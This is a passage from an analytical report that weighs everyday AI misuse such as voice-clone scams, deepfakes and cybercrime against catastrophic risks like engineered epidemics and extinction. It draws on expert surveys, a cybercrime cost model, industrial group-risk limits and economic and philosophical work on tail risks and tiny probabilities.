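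A listening study offers better evidence about AI. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on whether recordings were real or fake. Listeners recognised fakes about as often as in 2021, but they mistook 35.9 percent of real recordings for fakes, up from 27.3 percent. People who know that a test contains fakes are probably more suspicious than someone answering a call from a relative, so this error rate may be lower in daily life. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, describes the same danger in politics, where suspicion of deepfakes can lead people to reject real material.

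### What happened after past waves of fraud

The clearest case of fraud ending in mass violence is Albania in 1997. About two thirds of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. At their peak, the schemes owed investors $1.2 billion, almost half of the country's annual output. When they failed, people rioted, looters took a million weapons from the armouries, and the government fell. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis, 2000) puts the deaths at about 2,000, forty times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

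Many modest losses can therefore add up to a national catastrophe, but in this case they did so under extreme conditions. The losses came within a few months, and many people had sold their homes or livestock to invest. Victims also had an obvious reason to be angry at the government, because senior officials had appeared at the companies' events and the ruling party had taken the companies' donations. By comparison, even Gallup's estimate of American scam losses is only about 0.2 percent of annual output, and the victims lose their money at different times to different criminals.

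Albania also recovered. Output fell by about 7 percent in 1997, but Jarvis expected the long-term economic effects to be limited, partly because a new government made difficult reforms. Even this case is much stronger evidence for a risk of catastrophe than for a risk of permanent collapse.

In richer countries, people have usually adapted to fraud by changing what they trust. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008, clients withdrew about $363 billion from other investment advisers, according to Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*. The victims' own losses explain less than 5 percent of that, so most of the money probably belonged to people Madoff had never robbed. The researchers found no sign that it had returned four years later. But the clients still had their money, and they put at least 27 percent of it into bank accounts. The financial system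 kept working, though some savers probably earned less.

Email has survived decades of spam in much the same way, largely because filters catch most of it. When calls went unanswered, health workers in North Carolina sent texts and emails instead. Banks can also repair some of the damage. *Financial Scams and Consumer Trust* (2025), a PYMNTS survey for the payments company Block, found that 70 percent of scam victims who recovered nothing trusted their bank, compared with 90 percent of those who got most or all of their money back.

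In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh for leaving out this kind of correction. He argues that her scenario contains only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas people also protest, organise, and demand new rules. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to all fail in the same way at once.

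Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. Resistance also doesn't always make a society more stable. Jedlička himself thinks some of the most serious upheaval may come from how people react to the prospect of very advanced AI, as well as from the technology. Adaptation can also fail if AI lets criminals imitate each new safeguard faster than people can replace it. For example, someone who stops trusting voices may switch to video calls, which are easy to fake too.

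### What would show that harms interact

A change in the behaviour of people who haven't been victims would be a better sign that small harms are adding up than fraud totals. Totals can't settle the question because they may fall just when people stop using a service. Gurun and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing places with many Madoff victims to places with few, before and after the fraud came to light. Researchers could do the same for voice-clone scams by checking whether hospitals and banks find it harder to reach people in the areas where scammers are most active.

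An experiment in Kenya could establish the cause more directly. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* randomly varies people's beliefs about how common scams are and how well they can spot them, then measures whether they respond differently to genuine text messages. If people who think scams are common ignore more real messages, fraud does harm beyond its direct victims. If their behaviour doesn't change, adding up the individual harms may describe the total well enough.

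Either result would leave the later steps of Kasirzadeh's argument untested. To support those steps, researchers would have to find that places with more fraud and disinformation recover more slowly from a blackout or an epidemic, after allowing for poverty and weak government. They could also check whether trust returns once the scams stop. If it doesn't, the damage can build up from one wave of scams to the next.

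### One problem or two?

A company can treat fraud and pandemics as separate problems if their harms only add up, but if the harms interact, some work on fraud also limits the damage from a pandemic. Suppose an epidemic that would kill 1.4 million people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and calls left unanswered because of phone fraud would make it 1 percent deadlier. The unanswered calls would add 140 expected deaths a year to the epidemic's own 14,000. That strengthens the case for fighting phone fraud, but it is no substitute for preventing the epidemic. The 1 percent increase in deaths is invented, and a larger increase would strengthen the case in proportion.

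Kasirzadeh concludes that the usual division between social and existential risks is unsound. She wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to superintelligent AI. She also proposes that regulators in different sectors share data on growing weaknesses, as financial regulators do, and that a central body oversee the most advanced AI.

She acknowledges that many social risks have no existential implications. Her argument applies most to misuse that damages systems other people depend on, such as calls that imitate banks or health officials. A faked nude can devastate the woman it depicts without making a country less able to handle an epidemic. If companies fought everyday misuse only to prevent a collapse, they would have little reason to help that woman.

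## Which harm is larger when both are put on one scale?

This report has so far measured scams in dollars, faked images in victims, and epidemics in annual probabilities. Ranking them requires a common unit. Researchers have tried both dollars and a severity scale that experts apply by judgement. These can give opposite answers, largely because they equate a death with very different amounts of money.

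### Experts on a five-point scale

Saeri and colleagues made the broadest comparison, surveying 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

The study covered 24 risks from AI, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against it. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these two:

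| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

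On average, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95 percent interval from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. The average fell to 12 percent if companies and governments took affordable measures to reduce the risk. Fraud and scams scored no more than 3.44 out of 5 for mean severity, since they weren't among the five highest-scoring risks, while weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49. But even with affordable measures, experts gave every risk they rated, including fraud, at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm.

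The severity scores are a poor guide to expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that each score is the probability-weighted average of severity levels numbered 1 to 5. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. If a substantial loss is $10 million and a catastrophic one is $100 billion, the expected loss is $10 million for the first risk and $50 billion for the second, 5,000 times as much.

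The chance of catastrophe is easier to interpret, but it combines very different outcomes. After a trial run, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss now belongs to no level. It also left $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, 142 times as much.

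This greatly affects the expected harm we calculate from the 21 percent. If each catastrophe caused a $100 billion loss, the expected harm would be $21 billion over five years, or about $4 billion a year. If each killed a million people, it would be about $600 billion a year. Scams and cybercrime cause $50 billion of harm a year, so the same expert answer could make catastrophe a twelfth as harmful as them or twelve times as harmful.

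The scale also leaves unclear whether the $100 billion has to be lost in one event. One expert wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", evidently dividing $100 billion over five years. Another expert on the fraud question imagined a single incident in which criminals manipulate someone with access to a hospital or power grid, and gave severe harm a 5 percent chance. If most experts had read the scale the first expert's way and agreed about the losses, fraud would have scored close to 5. Its lower score suggests that they didn't, but some of the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks may still come from the accumulated losses of ordinary cybercrime.

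The categories are broad too. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes autonomous weapons used by armies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the fraud category to include blackmail and humiliating sexual images as well as theft. The fraud rating therefore covers several kinds of distributed misuse, and nobody can tell how much weight each expert gave to the images.

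The probabilities may be too high, since many of the experts volunteered and they rated their own fields. The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise, whereas the epidemic forecasts used medians. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the 24 probabilities can't be combined into an overall risk because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

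Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how much a given amount of effort would reduce each risk. The fall from 21 to 12 percent doesn't reliably show this, because the experts may have had different measures in mind, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The study can suggest which dangers are large, but not where an extra member of staff would do the most good.

### Cybercrime in dollars

Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem of vague levels by estimating additional harm in dollars, though only for cybercrime. They take an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide it among ten types of attack. They estimate how many extra attacks there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

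For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. That makes 16 million extra attempts, of which 12 percent succeed and do $10,000 of harm each:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The other types of attack work the same way.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
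| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
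| Unknown software flaws, well-defended targets | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Compromise of a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

The total is $67.90 billion a year. The top four rows, which are high-volume attacks that need little skill, account for $49.65 billion, or 73 percent.

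Little of the remaining $18.25 billion is catastrophic risk. Ransomware and data theft at large firms make up $18 billion of it, from 4,500 successful attacks that cost $4 million each on average. The four most severe types add only about $0.25 billion. Only two of those types cause more than $1 billion of harm per success on average, and together they contribute roughly $10 million a year, less than 0.02% of the total.

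That tiny share comes from assumptions rather than evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they call the dominance of low-skill attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". For attacks on critical infrastructure, they assume that existing attackers succeed 10 percent of the time and newcomers drawn in by AI only 0.2 percent of the time. If AI instead doubled the number of successful attacks on infrastructure and at national scale, those two categories would add $30 billion a year, not $10 million. Models have also improved since April, so the assumption that they hardly help with the hardest attacks is now less safe.

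Some evidence supports the 60 percent success rate against large firms. In a test on a simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack in six of ten attempts. But when Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4 percent. Using that rate would reduce the $18 billion figure for large firms to about $2.5 billion.

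Other choices raise or lower the total by tens of billions of dollars. The calculation counts the harm from extra attempts but not the harm from existing criminals becoming more successful. Raising the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent would add $16 billion. Making the same change for all of the top six rows would add $96.5 billion, more than the original total.

On the other hand, the total may be too high, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. This assumption is most doubtful for low-skill attacks, which account for most of the total, because banks and email providers already use AI against them. If defensive AI prevented half of the additional harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented three quarters, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

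The estimate of baseline harm from cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the estimate of additional harm ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The model doesn't cover epidemics, so it can't show whether cybercrime does more harm than catastrophes in general, but it does provide a figure to compare with estimates of catastrophic harm.

### The break-even probability

Instead of guessing the probability of a catastrophe, we can ask how high it would have to be for the expected harm to equal that of everyday misuse:

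break-even probability = yearly distributed harm ÷ (deaths × value of a statistical life)

Valued at $14.2 million each, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion in harm. Suppose AI adds $50 billion a year of distributed harm, which is close to the cyber model's figure for low-skill attacks. A million-death disaster then has the larger expected harm if AI raises its annual chance by more than 0.35 percentage points, or about one in 280, which is $50 billion divided by $14.2 trillion.

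The break-even point is proportional to the loss figure. The two American figures in the table are based on the assumption that a fifth of what AI-assisted criminals take would not have been taken without AI.

| Additional distributed harm | Per year | Break-even annual chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $0.18 billion | 0.0013% (1 in 79,000) |
| Scams on US adults, from Gallup's survey | $1.6 billion | 0.011% (1 in 8,900) |
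| Cyber model, low | $13.6 billion | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) |
| Round figure | $50 billion | 0.35% (1 in 280) |
| Cyber model, central | $67.9 billion | 0.48% (1 in 210) |
| Cyber model, high | $135.8 billion | 0.96% (1 in 105) |

The American rows overstate the relative harm of catastrophe because they compare losses in one country with deaths worldwide. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so if a disaster struck evenly, roughly 42,000 of the million dead would be Americans. Comparing the $1.6 billion in losses with only those deaths raises the break-even point from 0.011 to 0.27 percent.

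The dollar value assigned to a life has only a modest effect on the comparison within the range that American regulators use. With the FAA's testing range of $7.9 million to $18.5 million, the break-even annual chance of a million deaths runs from 0.63 to 0.27 percent for $50 billion a year in harm from everyday misuse. But governments in poorer countries use lower values, and an analyst who applied a tenth of the American figure worldwide would get 3.5 percent. At the $100,000 per death implied by the Delphi scale, the break-even chance would be 50 percent, and someone who used that value would almost always rank everyday misuse first.

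These loss figures cover only financial harm. In the earlier worked example on sexual deepfakes of children, the harm was equivalent to 60 to 1,050 deaths a year, depending on how severe the resulting anxiety was, or $0.9 billion to $15 billion at $14.2 million per death. If the share of children who become ill also varies, the range widens to $0.2 billion to $59 billion. At the top of that range, the images would do more harm than all the low-skill cyberattacks in the model and would add about 0.4 percentage points to the break-even probability. Such a high figure depends on invented rates of illness, but leaving the images out would value their harm at zero, which is certainly wrong.

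### How big is an average epidemic?

The epidemic forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's main scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic and causes 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the current rate, those deaths are worth $170 billion, more than even the high figure for cybercrime. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the added annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths was 1.2 percentage points. If each one killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected harm would be $17 billion, about a third of the $50 billion.

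The survey gives a higher probability than the governance centre's scenario but a lower harm, because it assumes a smaller epidemic than the scenario's average of 1.4 million deaths. The 0.1-point column in the next table is for people who find both forecasts too high. It assumes that AI accounts for half of the total annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak, which forecasters estimated at 0.2 percent after the laboratory trial with novices.

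| Average deaths per epidemic | Break-even for $50 billion a year | Expected harm if AI adds 0.1 points | Expected harm if AI adds 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5% | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| 1.4 million | 0.25% | $20 billion | $240 billion |
| 50 million | 0.007% | $710 billion | $8.5 trillion |

$50 billion of cybercrime is the larger harm in both columns if an average epidemic kills 100,000 people, but the epidemic is at least 14 times larger in both if it kills 50 million. The ranking depends on the probability only in the middle row. Better evidence on how far an engineered disease would spread could therefore do more to settle the ranking than another survey of how likely an attack is.

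A few very large epidemics can determine which harm ranks higher, because epidemic death tolls have a heavy tail. If 99 of 100 epidemics killed 100,000 people each and the remaining one killed 50 million, the average would be about 600,000 deaths, and the break-even point for $50 billion would fall from 3.5 to 0.6 percent.

The size of the catastrophe matters just as much when comparing the Delphi study with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. That gives 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths, whereas a 21 percent chance of exactly a million deaths gives 210,000.

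### How much of the harm would have happened anyway?

When the two harms are fairly close in size, the ranking can depend on how much of the fraud would not have happened without AI. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that criminals steal about $200 billion a year from individuals worldwide. Americans in Gallup's survey thought AI was involved in 12 percent of scams. If that share applied to losses worldwide, AI-assisted scams would take about $24 billion a year.

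An epidemic risk of 0.1 percentage points, with an average of 1.4 million deaths, has an expected harm of $20 billion. AI-assisted scams do slightly more harm than that if none of them would have happened without AI. If only half of them needed AI, they do $12 billion of harm, less than the epidemic risk, and if a fifth did, they do less than $5 billion.

The additional share also affects whether scams count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale. At $24 billion a year, AI-assisted scams would take $120 billion over five years and pass the $100 billion threshold without any single large event. If a fifth of that is additional, the five-year total is $24 billion, well below the threshold.

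Experts may have had the same difficulty with the other risks. When Slattery (2026) announced the study in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, the experts might be associating AI with dangers it hasn't increased. That is a fair objection to the 21 percent. States can build weapons and hackers can attack power grids without AI, and an expert who expects AI to have some part in most future attacks might count them all.

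The same test has to apply to epidemics. The forecasts of 0.85 and 1.2 points include only the risk that AI adds. The cyber model's $67.90 billion is also meant to include only what AI adds, so it is a fairer comparison than the full $500 billion that cybercrime costs.

### Do future people count?

Counting future people makes little difference to the estimated harm from a scam or most epidemics, because humanity would carry on much as before. It makes the most difference for extinction, which would also prevent future generations from existing.

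But extinction would rank first on many forecasts even if only people alive today counted. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to about $116,000 trillion. That is around a thousand times the world's annual output, so nobody could actually pay it. At that value, an annual extinction risk of only one in 2.3 million would produce an expected harm of $50 billion a year. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is about 0.005 percent a year. The expected harm would then be $5.7 trillion a year, over 100 times the $50 billion.

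Counting future people can change which harm ranks as larger for someone who thinks the risk is much lower than the superforecasters did. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 billion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that their lives count as much as ours. The break-even point for extinction then falls from one in 2.3 million to about one in 230 million. Someone who puts the annual risk at one in 50 million would therefore rank extinction as the larger harm, although they would rank it as the smaller one if they counted only living people.

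Counting people who don't yet exist could also change the result for an epidemic that leaves most people alive. Suppose an epidemic kills 1.4 million people and has a one in a million chance of starting a permanent collapse that prevents those 800 billion lives. That chance adds an expected loss of 800,000 lives, more than half the number the disease kills directly. The comparison therefore depends on a value judgment about whether to count future people and a factual estimate of how likely the collapse is. No past epidemic has caused such a collapse, and nobody can measure a chance that small.

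## Should rare disasters count for more than their expected harm?

Comparing risks by expected harm treats a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths as being as bad as ten certain deaths. The break-even chance of one in 280 for a million-death disaster depends on that assumption, and many people reject it. Some think deaths in a single disaster are worse than the same number spread over many accidents. Others object to adding up small losses, and think no number of $500 thefts could matter as much as a life.

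### Plain expected harm

Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole gave an early statement of the rule that a harm should be weighed by its probability as well as its severity in the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662). They complained that people who panic at thunder think about how terrible it would be to die by lightning and forget how rarely it happens.

The best argument for weighing disasters by their expected harm is that doing otherwise can make everyone less safe. Suppose a country of 10 million people must choose between 100 separate accidental deaths a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 9,000. The disaster has the lower expected toll, 90 deaths a year. If everyone is equally exposed, each resident's yearly risk of dying is 1 in 100,000 from the separate accidents and about 1 in 111,000 from the possible disaster. A government that chooses the accidents to avoid the possible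 disaster therefore raises every resident's risk.

Nine thousand deaths on one day do more damage than 9,000 spread over a century, because they overwhelm hospitals and may leave a town unable to function. The rule allows for this if the extra damage is counted as part of the harm. A harder objection concerns outcomes that a society won't risk, whatever the benefit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on risk. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

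### Limits on group risk

Regulators of chemical plants have had to turn that belief into numbers. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major industrial hazards, gives special weight to "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The usual method is a limit that gets stricter as the possible death toll rises. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives the general form:

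F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. C sets how strict the limit is overall, and α sets how quickly it tightens as N grows. If α is 1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, so disasters get no extra weight. If α is 2, it has to be 100 times as rare.

The British rule started as a single limit. HSE considers a site's risk intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people are likely to happen there more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, extended that limit to other death tolls by setting α to 1, which makes C equal to 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. The Dutch rule sets C at 0.001 and α at 2.

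| Deaths in one accident | British-style limit (0.01 ÷ N) | Dutch-style limit (0.001 ÷ N²) | How much stricter the Dutch limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 times |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year | 10,000 times |

The Dutch-style limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year from an accident that kills exactly ten people, but only 0.000001 from one that kills 1,000. In effect, each death in the larger accident counts 100 times as much.

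TU Delft attributes the square to the public's aversion to large death tolls. The British figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the danger from local industrial plants to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the limit may not suit even dam failures or stadium crushes, so it can't simply be applied to AI.

If the British-style line continued to 100,000 deaths, the limit for an event that large would be once in 10 million years. The most cautious of the earlier scenarios adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of such an epidemic, which is 10,000 times the limit. But a limit for one factory is a strange standard for a technology that the whole world uses. If 10,000 separate sites each posed a risk exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be as high as in that scenario.

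This dependence on what counts as one site is also the main theoretical objection. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argued that such limits lead to inconsistent judgements, and preferred minimising average harm. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample with a limit of 1 ÷ N. One plant has an accident that kills ten people once in ten years, and another has one that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each is exactly at its limit. Judged together against the sum of their limits, 2 ÷ N, they reach only 55 percent of what is allowed, although neither plant has changed. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to set a limit for each model, each company or the whole industry.

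Regulators have moved some way in that direction. HSE's withdrawn guidance used expected deaths as its preferred measure because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. In the Netherlands, a new Environment Act ended compulsory group risk calculations in January 2024. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, explains that the Act instead uses zones where fire, explosion or toxic gas could reach people. The densely populated province of South Holland chose to keep the calculation, but under its *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023), it can still approve a project above the line for other reasons, such as economic ones. Industrial safety is therefore a weaker precedent for giving disasters extra weight than the Dutch formula suggests.

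### When the worst cases dominate the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without giving large disasters any special weight. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he argued that the worst cases can outweigh everything else in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

Suppose there is a series of increasingly severe disasters, each a tenth as likely as the one before. If each does five times as much harm as the last, their contributions to expected harm shrink (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) and add up to 2. If each does 20 times as much harm, the contributions grow (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and their sum has no limit.

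Weitzman thinks our ignorance pushes us towards the second case. Suppose yearly losses follow a bell curve. If we know how widely they vary, the chance of a loss five standard deviations worse than average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate that variation from only ten past years, the chance of a loss five estimated standard deviations worse than average is about 1 in 3,700. The underlying danger is the same, but we can't rule out that losses vary much more than we have seen. More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because we rarely observe extreme events.

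Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that each lost dollar hurts more the poorer people become, without any upper bound. The expected value of protection against ruin then becomes infinite. He called this the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle". He didn't think societies should spend without limit. They can avoid the infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but how much protection is worth then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

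The theorem doesn't apply where we know in advance that damage is limited. A scammer can't take more than the victim can pay or borrow, so losses from fraud have a ceiling even if we estimate them badly. The ceiling for an engineered epidemic is far higher. Weitzman named pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers that might need this analysis, though he considered climate change more serious than any of them.

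In the best-known reply, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. A heavy tail alone isn't enough. In his simplified version, the chance of a collapse in consumption shrinks in proportion to c^k as consumption c approaches zero, and the value of an extra dollar grows in proportion to 1 ÷ c^α. Here α measures aversion to poverty. If it is 2, halving someone's income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them, and if it is 4, sixteen times. The expected value of an extra dollar stays finite as long as

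k + 1 > α

Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and most of his estimates were between 2 and 5. If k is 3, α would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which he considers higher than people normally show. But those falls were caused by wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, mostly in single countries that could still trade with others or receive aid. They may be a poor guide to a global disaster.

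Nordhaus also showed how evidence can help rule out some extreme outcomes. Weitzman had assumed a 1 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that the warming would be at most about 12°C, but there is no comparable record for AI.

Expected deaths among people alive today are finite because only about 8.2 billion people could die, but the total can still depend heavily on the maximum death toll. A hazard exactly on the British-style line at every death toll causes 0.075 expected deaths a year if no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, 0.14 if the maximum is a million, and 0.23 if an accident could kill everyone. A hazard on the Dutch-style line causes about 0.0016, almost regardless of the maximum. If epidemics get rarer with size even more slowly than the British-style line,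 the largest ones will account for most of the expected deaths.

Nordhaus's more important point for funding decisions is that the dismal theorem describes a danger but not what to do about it. If the worst asteroid strikes can't be prevented, they may have no bearing on what a government should do, even if they account for most of the expected harm. Similarly, a company that learns that most of the danger lies in extreme epidemics still needs to know whether its safeguards make them less likely.

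As Dethier observes, Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions, so more data won't fully settle their disagreement.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm seems to deserve extra weight, partly for a practical reason. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep an option open when we expect to learn more.

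Releasing an open-weight model is a good example because the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring $300 million in benefits, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and would also do $2 billion of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of $100 million ($300 million minus $200 million), so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose a year of testing would cost $50 million in delayed benefits and reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release only a safe model, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × $250 million, or $225 million.

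This result comes from counting the value of information and doesn't require giving the irreversible harm a special weight. It no longer holds if the company learns nothing during the year, because waiting would then cost $50 million and bring no benefit.

Everyday harms can be irreversible too. A woman can't erase a fake nude of herself once strangers have saved it, and a family can't undo a suicide. The very worst catastrophes differ in that humanity as a whole might never recover from them.

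### Existential risk and tiny probabilities

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second ends human history.

Nick Bostrom turned this into a rule for setting priorities in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that at least 10^16 people could live in the future if Earth stays habitable for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save an expected

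10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives

Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance that humanity avoids any existential catastrophe. His rule gives an ordinary epidemic little extra weight unless it makes a permanent collapse more likely.

The usual objection is that tiny chances of vast stakes would then determine every choice. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Bostrom himself illustrated it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him with magic. However little the man believes this, the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Nordhaus found the same flaw in the economic models behind the dismal theorem. They imply that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^20.

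One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, as American regulators often do (Adler 2007, *Why De Minimis?*). But a cutoff has a weakness much like that of the group limits. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic, a regulator who ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 will ignore them all, even though the chance that at least one of them starts an epidemic is nearly 1 percent. Weitzman also objected to treating a small and imprecise probability as exactly zero.

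Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) why every theory has trouble with tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten million instead. That seems a clear improvement, and so does each further trade that cuts your remaining chance by 0.1 percent and multiplies the lives saved by ten. After 20,000 such trades, you have about one chance in 500 million of saving an unimaginable number of people, and you will almost certainly save nobody. To avoid that result, you have to refuse one of the trades, however large the reward, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

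In practice, the objection is weaker against work on AI catastrophes than it may appear. The yearly risks of 0.1 or 1 percent that have been forecast are far from tiny, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The vast stakes also depend on counting future people. If only people alive today count, a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth less than saving one life.

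The objection does apply to individual decisions. Someone might justify hiring one more researcher by saying that it cuts extinction risk by one in 10 billion, which on Bostrom's figure would save an expected million lives. But nobody can measure such a small effect, or even tell whether the hire lowers the risk at all. The researcher might speed up a dangerous technology and raise the risk by the same amount, in which case the enormous stakes would count against the hire.

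### Can small losses outweigh a death?

Distributed harm is also hard to weigh, because it is large only if we add up losses to different people. The median scam in Gallup's American survey cost $500. A million such losses come to $500 million, equal to 35 deaths at the US value of a statistical life, but one can doubt whether they are worse than even one death.

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough small harms can outweigh a death. One of his arguments is that a death is less bad than some large number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those injuries is less bad than some number of still lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. He also pointed out that we already accept such trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people don't want one because it would make many drivers'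 trips slightly longer.

Norcross's argument doesn't establish how many small harms it takes to outweigh a large one. At the American value of a statistical life, a million $500 losses are worse than one death but much less bad than 1,000 deaths. It would take 28.4 million such losses to match 1,000 deaths.

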